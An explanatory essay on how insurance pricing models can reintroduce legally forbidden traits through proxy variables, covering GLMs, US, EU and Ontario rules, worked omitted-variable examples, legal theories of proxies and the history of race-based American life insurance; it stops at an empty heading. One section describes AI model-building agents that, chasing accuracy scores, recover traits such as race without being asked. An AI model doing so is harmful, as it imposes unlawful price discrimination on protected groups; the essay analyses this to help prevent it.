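# Keeping AI agents that build insurance pricing models from bringing back prohibited distinctions through proxy variables

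## How insurers set prices and what the law forbids

Insurers charge more to customers who will probably cost more in claims, and they estimate that cost with statistical models of past policies. Many legal systems forbid insurers from basing prices on certain traits, such as race, even where those traits would improve the estimate. A forbidden trait may still affect prices after it is left out of the data, because other facts, such as a customer's home address or credit history, often carry some of the same information. A permitted variable that carries this information is called a proxy. Actuaries, who estimate risk for insurers, were arguing about proxies long before anyone used AI to set prices. The problem has become harder now that AI agents can do much of the modelling themselves, trying large numbers of variables and combinations with little human involvement.

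### From expected claims to a premium

An insurer has to set a price before it knows how much a customer's claims will cost. Most customers make no claim in a given year and a few make expensive ones, so the insurer bases the price on the expected claim cost, which is the average yearly cost of claims across a large group of similar customers. If 3 drivers in 100 have an accident each year and the average accident costs $6,000, the expected claim cost is 0.03 × $6,000, or $180 per driver.

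*A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) examines about 768,000 vehicles that one insurer covered in Québec in 2016 and 2017. Roughly 97% of the records showed no claim for at-fault damage. Across all the vehicles, the claims averaged about $190 per vehicle per year.

If an insurer charged every driver the same average price, careful drivers would find cheaper offers elsewhere. The remaining customers would cost more than the average to insure, and the insurer would have to raise its price. Insurers therefore divide customers by rating factors, the characteristics of a customer, property or vehicle that they use to set the price. The Québec data had 16 explanatory variables of this kind, covering the driver, the vehicle and the territory.

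The standard tool for turning rating factors into prices is the generalised linear model, or GLM. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized linear models for insurance rating*, describe its use for classifying risks as nearly universal. In the form most common in insurance, the model starts from a base amount and multiplies it once for each rating factor:

expected claim cost = base × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

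Statisticians usually write the same model with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

ln E[Y | x] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here Y is the yearly claim cost, x₁ to xₖ describe the customer, and each β is a weight that the fitting procedure estimates from past claims. The base is e raised to the power β₀, and each multiplier is e raised to the power βx for its factor. A multiplier of 1.50 means the model predicts a claim cost 50% higher than for a reference customer who is otherwise the same.

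That last condition is the main reason for using a model. If young drivers tend to own older cars, a simple comparison of young and middle-aged drivers would mix the effect of the driver's age with the effect of the car's age. A GLM estimates all the multipliers together, so it can separate the two effects. But it can only separate the effects of variables that are in the model, which matters when the law prohibits using one of them.

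The table below shows invented figures for pricing a 22-year-old city driver's policy. The reference customer is 45, lives in a suburb, drives an average distance and has had no recent accidents.

| Item | This customer | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base expected claim cost | | | $200.00 |
| Age of driver | 22 | 1.80 | $360.00 |
| At-fault accidents in the past three years | One | 1.50 | $540.00 |
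| Distance driven per year | Low | 0.90 | $486.00 |
| Territory | City centre | 1.20 | $583.20 |
| Expenses and profit | Same for everyone | 1.25 | **$729.00** |

The reference customer would pay $200 × 1.25, or $250. Actual rating plans have more factors, each with many levels, but an outsider can still read them row by row. If a plan had a multiplier for religion, a regulator would see it. More flexible machine learning models can capture complicated interactions among variables, but they generally do not reduce to a table that anyone could check this way.

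### Two tests under one name

States are the main regulators of insurance pricing in the United States, and most require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The Texas Insurance Code's *Rates* chapter, for example, defines a rate as excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-term profit for the coverage provided. A rate is inadequate if it is too low to sustain projected losses and expenses, and if continuing to use it would endanger the insurer's solvency or substantially harm competition. Both tests concern the overall level of prices.

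The third test concerns differences between customers and has two separate parts. First, a Texas rate is unfairly discriminatory if it is not based on sound actuarial principles, or if it bears no reasonable relationship to the losses and expenses that the insurer can expect from different risks. An insurer that charged left-handed drivers double, with no evidence that they cost more to insure, would fail this part. Second, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if it is based "wholly or partly" on race, creed, color, ethnicity or national origin. The Texas Insurance Code's *Prohibited Rates* chapter repeats the whole definition for rates used anywhere under the code.

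The phrase has two meanings, and they can conflict. Under the first, a price difference is fair if it matches a difference in expected cost, so better prediction makes prices fairer. Under the second, a price difference based on a forbidden trait is unfair regardless of the evidence about cost. Someone who builds a model using only the first meaning will count every gain in accuracy as an improvement, including a gain that comes from a forbidden trait.

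In *Discrimination*, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) uses "unfair" for differences that statistical evidence does not support and "unlawful" for those that a legislature has banned regardless of the evidence. According to the Academy, legislatures ban the use of a trait when they judge that its social harm outweighs its predictive value. The Academy also uses "unjust" for differences that society finds objectionable, some of which are both lawful and statistically sound. These categories overlap and shift over time. US statutes often use "unfairly discriminatory" for both unfair and unlawful differences, as does the rest of this discussion.

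The Texas Insurance Code's *Prohibited Discrimination* chapter shows how much depends on which part of the law a trait falls under. It starts with a general ban on charging people different rates for the same coverage because of a series of traits:

- race, color, religion or national origin;
- age, gender, marital status or geographic location;
- disability or partial disability.

The law makes an exception, for the second and third lines only, when an insurer's price differences rest on sound underwriting or actuarial principles with a reasonable link to losses. A Texas insurer with good claims data may therefore charge 22-year-olds more than 45-year-olds, but it may not vary prices by religion, however much data it has.

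Legislatures can also change which rule applies to a trait, or to part of one. Texas insurers may generally use marital status to set rates if actuarial evidence supports doing so. Since September 1, 2025, however, they may not charge a widowed person a different rate from the one that person would pay if married, even if actuarial evidence supports the difference.

### Which traits, where, and for which insurance

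The traits that insurers may not use in pricing differ from country to country, even among wealthy countries with similar insurance markets. Sex is the best-known case, and a car insurance model with a multiplier for sex can be lawful in Texas but unlawful in France. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a provision that had allowed member states to permit sex-based premiums where accurate data supported them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers have had to apply the resulting unisex rule to new contracts since December 21, 2012.

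The European ban applies only to the premiums and benefits of individuals, so insurers may still collect data on sex and use it in aggregate, for instance to work out how much money to hold in reserve. The ban also excludes occupational pensions. Data on sex may therefore be in the company's database for a legitimate reason, even though the pricing model is not allowed to use it.

Ontario bans more than demographic traits. Its *Automobile Insurance* regulation (1990), as later amended, forbids car insurers to classify risks by credit history, credit rating, income, employment history, net worth or home ownership, among other things. A separate rule from the province's financial regulator, FSRA's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices*, explicitly names the credit-based insurance score. This score is computed from a person's credit report to predict insurance claims, and differs from the score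 a bank uses for lending. Insurers in most US states may use such scores for car insurance, and the main dispute there is whether they act as a proxy for race. In Ontario the score is itself a forbidden factor, so whether a variable counts as a proxy or as the protected attribute depends on where the customer lives.

The rules also vary by type of insurance. In Texas, a life or health insurer may not charge someone more for being a victim of family violence, but the subchapter that contains this ban does not cover car or home insurance. The Ontario credit rules apply to car insurance. A single list of banned columns is therefore not enough for a company that sells several products in several places.

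### Using a trait and affecting a group

So far the bans have concerned direct use of a trait, where the insurer knows a customer's race or sex and prices by it. US lawyers call this intentional discrimination disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention a trait still falls more heavily on one group. European and Australian law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination, but Xin and Huang point out in *Anti-discrimination Insurance Pricing* that the terms do not match exactly. In their usage, indirect discrimination can also include the deliberate use of a stand-in for the trait.

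Suppose an insurer adds $100 to the premium of anyone who parks on the street. The rule is the same for everyone and does not use ethnicity. But if 60% of one ethnic group park on the street and 30% of another do, the first group pays an average of $60 per person in surcharges and the second pays $30.

The $100 surcharge for street parking could have more than one explanation. Passing traffic may damage parked cars, and the damage may cost $100. Or street parking may account for only $70 of that cost, with the other $30 added because parking stands in for ethnicity, which is associated with claims for some other reason. That $30 is a proxy effect, the part of a variable's weight that comes from its link to a protected attribute and not from its own link to cost. The average gap between the groups would be the same in both cases. An insurer's prices could therefore have a large disparate impact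 with no proxy effect, and someone who compared only average premiums could not tell.

The European Commission's guidelines draw much the same distinction. Insurers may keep using factors that correlate with sex if those are "true risk factors in their own right". In the Commission's example, a motor insurer should be able to set prices by engine size, even though men on average drive cars with more powerful engines, but not by the driver's height or weight. This rule is sensible for familiar variables like these, where most people have a view about which ones affect driving and which merely indicate that the driver is male. It gives much less guidance about a variable that combines six columns of data and has no obvious meaning.

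Other rules aim at deliberate evasion. The Texas provisions on family violence let life and health insurers keep using permitted criteria, such as a person's medical condition, if they apply them consistently and not as a mere pretext for evading the ban. The Ontario regulator has a broader power, because its definition of a prohibited factor includes anything it determines to be "an estimate of, a surrogate for or analogous to" a factor already on the list. But the regulator has to make that determination, and it can do so only for a variable it knows about. Xin and Huang find that authorities have more commonly dealt with indirect discrimination in insurance by restricting particular well-known proxies, such as zip codes, occupations and credit information.

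### When an agent builds the model

All of these rules developed around models that people built by hand. In the Québec study, for instance, the team began with more than 30 candidate variables and cut them to 16 under the supervision of senior actuaries. At that scale, a person can examine each variable and ask why it is in the model.

A model-building agent is an AI system that works over many steps, writing and running code to prepare data, construct new variables, and fit and select predictive models. A user might give it a table of past policies and ask for the most accurate possible forecast of claims. The agent tries a change, checks the model's accuracy score, and keeps only the changes that improve it. It might add census data by postcode, or combine a car's age with its owner's payment method. The result may be a conventional generalized linear model (GLM) or a model that is far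 harder to interpret.

This process can lead to discrimination that nobody intended. Côté and colleagues note that pricing data often reveal sensitive traits indirectly, since location can indicate ethnicity and occupation often reflects gender, and that more data make it more likely that some combination of variables will reveal such a trait. If the trait also predicts claims, that combination will tend to improve the model's score, which gives the agent a reason to keep it. A person who picked the same variable because it tracked race would have made a decision that an investigator could ask about. With an agent, the insurer may have removed the race column and given no improper instruction, yet received a model that is more accurate because the agent recovered a forbidden trait nobody asked it to find.

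## How a removed variable leaves its effect behind

Deleting a protected attribute from an insurer's data leaves the claims records unchanged. If one group's claims cost more than another's, that difference remains in the data, and a model fitted to those data will attribute much of it to whichever remaining variables best distinguish the groups.

### The unaware price

Let D be the protected attribute and x a permitted variable, and write m(x, d) for the expected claim cost of customers who have the value x and belong to group d. An insurer that was free to use D would base each customer's price on m(x, d). If the insurer simply leaves D out, the best prediction available is the average cost of everyone with the same x, whichever group they belong to. That average is the unaware price:

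E[Y | x] = Σ_d m(x, d) × P(d | x)

P(d | x) is the share of customers with the value x who belong to group d. So x affects the price both through its own link to cost, in m(x, d), and through the mix of groups, in P(d | x). Averaging past claims is enough to produce this effect, even if the model never estimates anyone's group.

Consider an invented population with two groups of equal size, where the expected claim cost in dollars is

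400 + 200d + 100x

Members of group 1 cost $200 more than members of group 0 who are otherwise the same. A long commute adds $100 to anyone's expected cost. Let x be 1 for customers with a long commute and 0 for everyone else. In group 1, 80% of people have a long commute, compared with 20% in group 0.

Because the groups are equally large, 80% of long commuters and 20% of short commuters belong to group 1. The unaware price is therefore 500 + 200 × 0.8, or $660, for a long commute and 400 + 200 × 0.2, or $440, for a short one. The commute itself accounts for $100 of the $220 gap, and the proxy effect accounts for the other $120.

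In a rating plan, this would appear as a multiplier of 1.50 for a long commute. The correct multiplier is 1.25 within group 0 and about 1.17 within group 1. A regulator reading the plan would see an ordinary rating factor with a plausible explanation and a somewhat large multiplier.

The same result holds for any cost of the form α + βx + γd. If the share of customers in group 1 is higher by δ among those with x = 1 than among those with x = 0, a model without D gives x the weight

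β + γδ

In this example, the weight is 100 + 200 × 0.6 = 220. Statisticians call the extra term, 200 × 0.6, omitted-variable bias. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) quotes the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, who call the problem "simply classic omitted variable bias". The term is zero if the trait does not predict cost once x is in the model (γ = 0), or if x carries no information about the trait (δ = 0). It can also be negative. If long commutes were four times as common in group 0 instead, the weight would be 100 − 120 = −20, and the insurer would give long commuters a $20 discount even though long commutes raise their costs.

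The formula also suggests looking for proxy effects by fitting the model with and without D and comparing the weights on x. In this population, the weight is 100 with D and 220 without it. Statistical tests for proxy effects build on this comparison, and the discrimination-free price uses the weight of 100, without the extra 120 that appears when D is left out. Both the tests and the price require data on the protected attribute, so an insurer that has deleted that data can't use either.

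The table compares what each type of customer costs with what the insurer charges, before expenses and profit.

| Customer | Expected cost | Unaware price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, short commute | $400 | $440 | +$40 |
| Group 0, long commute | $500 | $660 | +$160 |
| Group 1, short commute | $600 | $440 | −$160 |
| Group 1, long commute | $700 | $660 | −$40 |

People in the cheaper group who resemble the costlier one pay the largest overcharge. On average, group 1 pays $616 and group 0 pays $484, a gap of $132. If the insurer charged $100 for a long commute and nothing for group membership, the gap would be $60.

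### Adding a variable with no effect on cost

Now suppose the insurer also records each customer's email provider. Let z be 1 for people who use a certain provider, again 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Within each group, email and commuting are unrelated, and email has no effect at all on claims. A model that uses both variables produces four prices:

| | Uses the provider (z = 1) | Does not (z = 0) |
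|---|---|---|
| Long commute | $688 | $600 |
| Short commute | $500 | $412 |

In group 1, 64% of customers have both a long commute and the provider, compared with 4% in group 0. A customer with both is therefore 16 times as likely to come from group 1 as from group 0. That makes the probability of group 1 about 94%, and the price is 500 + 200 × 0.94. The probability is 50% for customers with only one of the characteristics, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and about 6% for customers with neither.

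The insurer now charges $88 for an email provider, and the weight on a long commute has fallen from $220 to $188. The total proxy effect has grown from $120 to $176, with $88 coming from each variable. Someone watching only the commute would see its proxy effect fall from $120 to $88 and might count this as progress.

Adding email also makes the model more accurate. With the commute alone, not knowing the customer's group adds 6,400 to the average squared error of the predictions. With email included, it adds about 4,700. A model-building agent would therefore keep the email variable if its data included enough policies to detect the gain.

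Further variables of the same kind continue the process. Each one multiplies the odds that a customer belongs to group 1 by four, or divides them by four. As the evidence accumulates, P(d | x) approaches 1 for the customer's actual group and 0 for the other, and the sum in the formula approaches the single term m(x, d), which is the price the law forbids. The average gap between what the two groups pay rises accordingly:

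| Basis of the price | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|
| Commute, at its own effect of $100 | $60 |
| Commute, D left out | $132 |
| Commute and 1 irrelevant variable | $166 |
| Commute and 4 irrelevant variables | $222 |
| Commute and 9 irrelevant variables | $250 |
| Commute and the protected attribute itself | $260 |

Real variables overlap, so a tenth one usually adds less than it does here. But a set of variables can predict the protected attribute well even if no single one looks suspicious, so it is important to test them together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of proxies in a dataset this way. It trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other variables and computes its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the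 other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the invented population, the commute alone gives 0.80, and adding email raises it to about 0.90.

The extra $200 for group 1 may also be inaccurate, because it is a difference in recorded cost, and records can be wrong in ways that differ by group. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of crime data, where police patrol poorer neighborhoods more heavily and so record more offenses there. In experiments on seven datasets, they corrupted the training data and tested the models on clean data. They found that proxies combined with biased outcome labels could do far more harm than having too few examples of a group. If an insurer's claims records had a similar bias, proxies would carry it into prices along with any real difference in cost.

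### Proxy discrimination without intent

Prince and Schwarcz built a legal definition of proxy discrimination around this mechanism. A practice qualifies if it has a disparate impact and its usefulness to the firm comes "at least in part" from that impact.

Prince and Schwarcz illustrate this with a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which are strong predictors of certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims in a model that included each applicant's genes. The higher price would fall mainly on African Americans, but Prince and Schwarcz think membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that included race. They assume that income, access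 to healthcare and similar variables explain any racial difference in life expectancy. Under the omitted-variable formula, those variables must also be in the insurer's model. If they are missing, race will still predict claims, and some of the weight on the Facebook group may come from race.

This definition does not require intent, although historically proxy discrimination was usually intentional. When legislatures banned racial discrimination by banks and insurers in the mid-twentieth century, many firms turned to redlining, refusing to serve mostly Black neighborhoods because of who lived there. The insurer in the Facebook example only asked for a forecast of claims. It may not know that the model uses the group or, if it does, why membership predicts claims.

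Prince and Schwarcz argue that people rarely discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and that checking obvious candidates, such as zip codes, usually prevents it. But they consider it "virtually inevitable" with AI whenever the law bans a directly predictive trait. They call a trait directly predictive when no permitted data captures the same information about the outcome more directly. Removing the obvious proxies then leads the system to less obvious ones. In the invented population, an insurer that banned the email variable could reproduce almost the same prices with a few other variables that nobody had questioned.

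How long the problem lasts depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish several situations:

- **Causal.** The trait itself produces the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is their clearest case, since people whose gene crosses a certain threshold essentially always develop the disease. More data will only improve the proxies for it.
- **Opaque.** The trait stands in for something that nobody can currently measure well. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to record. Devices that log sudden braking may gradually make sex less useful.
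- **Indirect.** The trait stands in for something measurable that the model happens to lack. An employer that needs tall workers but has no data on height may end up with a model that infers sex from viewing habits. Adding height to the data solves the problem.

Real traits tend to combine these. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because of measurable habits like smoking, and partly for social reasons that are hard to quantify. Prince and Schwarcz admit that telling the situations apart in practice is extremely hard. But the distinction qualifies the claim that more variables bring prices closer to the forbidden ones. If the extra $200 for group 1 came entirely from night driving, and the insurer began recording it, γ would fall to zero and both the commute and the email provider would lose their proxy effects. A new variable can therefore make the problem worse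 or better, and an accuracy score will go up in both cases.

Some proxy effect can therefore fairly be called "inevitable", because when γ and δ are both present, something else rarely offsets them exactly. The effect can still be small. If a trait adds $5 to expected cost, the total proxy effect is at most $5, even if the model uses the variable's link to the trait many times.

### What makes a variable a proxy

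Comparing a variable's weight with and without D separates cases that look alike in a rating plan. In the model that uses both email provider and commute, adding D reduces the weight on email provider from $88 to zero, so it is a pure proxy. The weight on commute falls from $188 to $100, so it is a partial proxy. Engine size, the European Commission's example of a legitimate factor, can correlate with sex without having a proxy effect. Suppose that in a different population a large engine adds $100 to expected cost, 80% of men and 20% of women have one, and sex makes no further difference. The weight on engine size is then $100 whether or not the model includes sex, although men pay more on average.

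Engine size is not a proxy for sex here only because sex has no remaining effect on cost in that population. If men also cost more to insure for an unrelated reason that the model did not capture, engine size would become a partial proxy, like the commute. The European Commission's test of whether something is a true risk factor in its own right is not enough to identify proxies, because a long commute would pass and still have more proxy effect than genuine effect when used alone.

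Some scholars dispute that a change in weight is what makes a variable a proxy. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the law professor Hellman (2025) sorts the existing accounts into statistical, historical and intentional ones, and finds a case that each handles badly. Against Prince and Schwarcz's statistical account, Hellman describes a bank whose algorithm has no data on race and uses zip codes to predict loan repayment, so Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately lose access to loans. Many people would call zip code a proxy for race here, but Hellman argues that it does not count as one under Prince and Schwarcz's account, because zip codes also reflect wealth and income and would still predict repayment in a model that included race.

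This objection relies on a stricter definition than the one Prince and Schwarcz wrote. Hellman takes them to require that a variable predict the outcome *only* because of its link to the trait, whereas they require this "at least in part". Their own Facebook example invites the strict reading, since membership there would stop predicting claims altogether if the model included the trait. The email provider is a proxy under either definition, but the commute is a proxy only under the one they wrote. Their definition also covers the bank's zip code if adding race would reduce its weight at all.

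Historical accounts attribute the connection between a proxy and a protected group to a past injustice. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, for example, holds that a feature is a proxy when acts of discrimination started the chain of causes that explains which people it picks out. This works well for zip codes in segregated cities but badly for a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, because they would probably seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them.

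US constitutional law defines proxies by intent. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for state jobs, at a time when nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women. By that standard, Hellman points out, machine learning would involve almost no proxies, since nobody tells the system to look for them.

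Hellman does not think the facts can show which account is correct, because each describes a way people use the word. Hellman finds it more useful to ask when the law should treat a variable as if it were the protected trait, which depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits. Hellman argues that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them, so a variable should count as the trait if using it would send a similar message. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, clearly meets this test. Zip code is a closer case, and the argument for counting it rests on what people associate with redlining.

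Hellman's view would have an odd result for models that agents build. Nobody reads a message into a feature that combines six columns of an insurer's data, because nobody has heard of it. Its entire weight could come from race, and it still probably wouldn't count as a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz would count it as one, for a reason that fits insurance well. Legislatures that ban the use of a trait despite its predictive value are trying to prevent certain outcomes for the people who have it, so it makes little difference how the price came to depend on the trait.

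In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) surveyed earlier definitions and concluded that no single one is clearly right. Tschantz breaks them into elements that a given case may or may not have. The most basic is capacity, or how accurately a variable can recreate the trait. Others include whether the model actually uses the variable and whether its decisions end up associated with the trait. In these terms, Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires that the model use the variable because of its capacity. Engine size in the example above has capacity, affects the price and leaves men paying more, but its capacity is not the reason the model uses it.

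Tschantz treats being a proxy as a matter of degree, and warns that so many variables have some capacity to act as proxies that an auditor who went looking for one could accuse almost any of them. The result can also depend on which population the auditor examines, because a correlation might be absent across Georgia as a whole but strong in Atlanta. An insurer's δ is therefore specific to the customers it was measured on, and a variable approved using data from one state may have a much larger proxy effect in another.

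### How much of the gain in accuracy comes from the trait

None of this establishes how much real models depend on inferring protected traits. The most relevant evidence comes from mortgage lending. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) identifies two ways a better prediction method could affect racial groups differently. The first, which the paper calls triangulation, is recovering an excluded trait from the other variables. The second, flexibility, is fitting the true relationship between permitted variables and the outcome more closely.

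A flexible model can treat groups differently even when group membership has no effect of its own on risk. Suppose that borrowers with very low or very high values of some variable are more likely to default, a pattern that a curve can capture but a straight line can't. If one group has more people at the extremes, the group will look riskier once the lender switches to the curve, even though the model hasn't inferred who belongs to it. Triangulation, in which the model does infer group membership from other variables, can produce a similar result. If the true relationship is a straight line but one group defaults more often and has more people at the extremes, a lender using a curve will charge more at the extremes because more of that group's members are there.

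In slides on the same study, also titled *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2023) describe an attempt to separate the two. They used data on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013, including income, credit scores, loan terms and race, to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They started with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that did not include race. They then added race, and finally replaced the regression with a machine learning model that also included race. They attributed this last model's further improvement to flexibility, because race was already an input and did not have to be inferred.

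Race accounted for 5.9% of the improvement in AUC, 7.9% of the improvement in precision and 2.0% of the improvement in R², the share of variation that a model explains. Machine learning accounted for the rest. The exact split depends on the order of the steps, but Fuster and colleagues report that most of the gain came from machine learning's flexibility in either order. The effects of machine learning still differed by race.

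This is good evidence that a model can become more accurate without recovering race. It also means that an insurer could remove every proxy effect from a flexible model and still see prices rise for one group. The study is less reassuring about agents that search for new data, because its variables were mostly standard ones that mortgage lenders use. An agent might have hundreds of columns and could construct thousands more.

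A small gain in accuracy can also accompany a large change in prices. Claims vary so much by chance that even a perfect pricing model leaves most of the variation unexplained. Suppose individual claims in the invented population vary around their expected cost with a standard deviation of $3,000. Adding the protected attribute to the model that uses only the commute would then reduce the average squared error by less than 0.1%, but it would cut the charge for a long commute from $220 to $100.

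## What happened when insurers were forbidden to use a trait

When the law forbids an insurer to use a trait that predicts cost, the insurer can do more than delete the trait and refit its model. It can avoid the customers it used to charge more, or use another variable in the trait's place. It can also charge everyone the same, so that lower-cost customers pay part of the cost of higher-cost ones, which economists call a cross-subsidy. American life insurers did all of these at one time or another after states began banning race-based prices. The European ban on pricing by sex is more recent, and some of its reported effects are still only suspected.

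### Race in American life insurance

In the 1870s a few American companies began selling industrial insurance, small life policies that working-class families bought mainly to pay for burials. Agents went door to door collecting premiums of a few cents a week. Heen's *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (2009) reports that Prudential and Metropolitan Life (now MetLife), which came to dominate the business, at first gave Black and white customers the same terms.

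*Managing Risk, Managing Race* (Wiggins 2013) describes an 1881 Prudential survey that found death rates about 50% higher among Black policyholders. That year, Prudential cut the benefits on new policies for Black adults by a third without lowering the premium, and raised the weekly premium for Black infants from three cents to five. Metropolitan adopted the same reduced benefits later in the year. The cut for adults matches the survey, because if people die at 1.5 times the usual rate, a given premium will pay for roughly 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the usual benefit. These prices would have passed a test that checks only whether price differences match differences in cost.

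In 1884, Massachusetts forbade life insurers to distinguish between white and Black customers in premiums or death benefits. The legislature anticipated that companies might turn Black applicants away instead, so it required any company that did so to provide, on request, a doctor's certificate stating that the reason was the applicant's health and not color. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and Minnesota had passed similar laws by 1895.

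But the companies could avoid Black customers without refusing them, and they did so in Massachusetts by no longer soliciting them. As more states passed bans, Prudential stopped soliciting Black customers everywhere. It would still issue a policy at the ordinary rate to a Black person who applied, but few did. Metropolitan told its agents not to solicit Black customers in states with bans and kept selling to them on worse terms elsewhere. It equalized its rates in 1894, but only after it had begun requiring a full medical examination of every Black applicant.

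Later methods relied on agents' commissions. From 1907, Metropolitan paid agents no commission for selling standard policies to Black customers. John Hancock, the third large company in the business, paid no commission on Black customers' policies until about 1953, according to an expert witness for the company whom Heen cites. Neither practice changed the premium, so an inspector who checked only whether two customers of the same age paid the same rate would have found nothing wrong.

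Company histories and court records document this avoidance thoroughly. It divided the market by race, and Black-owned life insurers built up the part that white companies had abandoned, as the American Academy of Actuaries' *Book Review* of Wiggins's later work notes.

### What was wrong with Hoffman's statistics

In 1896 Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. He argued that Black Americans died younger because of inherited racial traits rather than how they lived, and that they would eventually die out. Prudential had cut benefits for Black policyholders fifteen years earlier, so the book can't have been the original basis for that decision, but it gave insurers an argument against the state bans. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a note in a medical journal, quotes Hoffman calling it "the height of folly" to give the races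 equal rates. In *The Requirements of Risk*, Bouk argues that insurers' belief that different risks required different treatment survived the bans and eventually undermined them.

The book's most serious flaw was its lack of a proper comparison. Hoffman collected figures from ten large cities, where the yearly death rate was 20.12 per 1,000 for white residents and 32.61 for Black residents. The mathematician Kelly Miller, in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, asked whether Black residents died at higher rates than white people who lived in the same conditions, which Hoffman had not checked. This is omitted-variable bias again. Hoffman's comparison left out poverty, crowded housing and lack of medical care, so he attributed their effects to race. One of his own sources reported that half of the Black children who died had never seen a doctor.

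The closest thing to a controlled comparison was the US Army, where Black and white soldiers were of similar ages and had the same food, work and medical care. Miller pointed out that the death rate among Black soldiers in 1895 was almost half its average from 1883 to 1892, and lower than the rate among white soldiers. Soldiers are healthier than most people, so these figures don't prove that equal conditions would have closed the gap for everyone, but they are hard to reconcile with a fixed racial trait.

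Hoffman's forecast of extinction depended on the 1890 census, which showed that the Black population had grown by 13.5% in ten years, compared with 22% in the decade before. A similar fall in growth had previously taken seventy years, and Miller thought that census takers in the South had probably missed people. Even if the count was right, the Black population had grown about as fast as the white population, which grew by 13.35% once Miller subtracted immigrants. Hoffman also gave little weight to evidence that conditions were improving. In Memphis, the Black death rate fell from 43 per 1,000 in the early 1880s to 21 in the early 1890s, although in Charleston it barely changed. Some of the book's other claims rested on tiny samples, including a comparison of brain weights that used 24 people to represent the entire white population.

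One of Miller's arguments was weak. Miller noted that Mississippi, with its large Black population, had a lower death rate in 1880 than Massachusetts. But those totals combine both races, and far more people in Massachusetts lived in cities, so the comparison is little evidence about Black death rates.

Despite these criticisms, the gap in insurers' records was real. A 1939 study of industrial insurance still found that death rates among Black policyholders averaged 83% above those of white policyholders. A model that included race would have predicted deaths more accurately than one without it. Hoffman was wrong about the cause of the gap, and the cause matters for whether the gap will last and whether it is fair to charge people for it.

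MetLife used race as a proxy for poverty. Its staff eventually recognized this and decided that it made no difference. Deseret News' *A history of bias by MetLife* quotes a 1950 company report in which they considered whether poor jobs and low incomes might explain the higher mortality. If so, they wrote, using race "automatically takes all such factors into account in a simple, inexpensive way."

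Insurers were also selective about which differences they charged for. Heen cites a study of Metropolitan's industrial customers from 1911 to 1916. Among people aged 35 to 44, the death rate of Black men was 20% higher than that of white men, while the death rate of white men was more than 72% higher than that of white women. Metropolitan had separate plans for Black customers, but neither it nor the other industrial insurers charged men more than women.

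### Replacing the question about race

In 1948 Metropolitan abolished the class of policies that it had sold mainly to Black customers, and in the early 1960s the industry adopted a single mortality table for industrial insurance. The table came from white policyholders' deaths, with margins added partly to allow for the racial mix of a company's customers. Using a single table created a cross-subsidy, because Black policyholders still died younger on average. Heen attributes the change mainly to the civil rights movement and to new ideas about race after the Second World War, and only in small part to laws or court orders. Death rates were also falling for everyone, so companies could equalize terms as part of a general price cut, and white customers lost only some of the reduction they might otherwise have had.

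Unequal treatment by race continued after prices became equal. By the early 1960s MetLife was ordering a background check on every non-white applicant for its better-priced policies, but on white applicants only at certain ages or for certain sizes of policy. An investigator might question neighbors and bankers about the applicant's habits. In 1966 New York and New Jersey stopped insurers from collecting data on customers' race, so MetLife could no longer order checks based on race.

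The company had already prepared an alternative called area underwriting. It would order a background check on anyone who lived in a listed neighborhood. An internal memo from October 1965 said this could start before the company introduced application forms "which will not have a question on race". The list covered 108 neighborhoods in Manhattan alone. The researcher responsible for the map wrote that it relied on factors other than race, such as housing quality and the number of residents in unskilled jobs, but also that three fifths of the residents were non-white or Puerto Rican. By the early 1970s, MetLife was using the method in more than 90 cities.

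This is the best-documented case of an insurer substituting another variable for a banned one, although the company used the variable to decide whom to investigate, not what to charge. The dated memos prove the substitution. The map alone would not have, because poor housing and unskilled work are plausible signs of a shorter life, and an insurer could have chosen them without thinking about race. A MetLife vice president later denied that the checks had disadvantaged Black applicants, saying that underwriters judged each case without regard to race.

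The memos came to light because old policies were still in force decades later. In 2002 MetLife settled a class action and an investigation by New York's insurance department, in agreements worth about $160 million to customers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *MetLife to Settle Race-Based Practices Case* (2002). The company did not admit wrongdoing. Investigators had reviewed more than 750,000 pages of documents, according to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Regulatory Settlement Agreement*. Another insurer, American General, had agreed in 2000 to pay $206 million, mostly to Black policyholders in five Southern states. Some of them were still paying up to a third more than white customers that year.

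### Sex in European insurance

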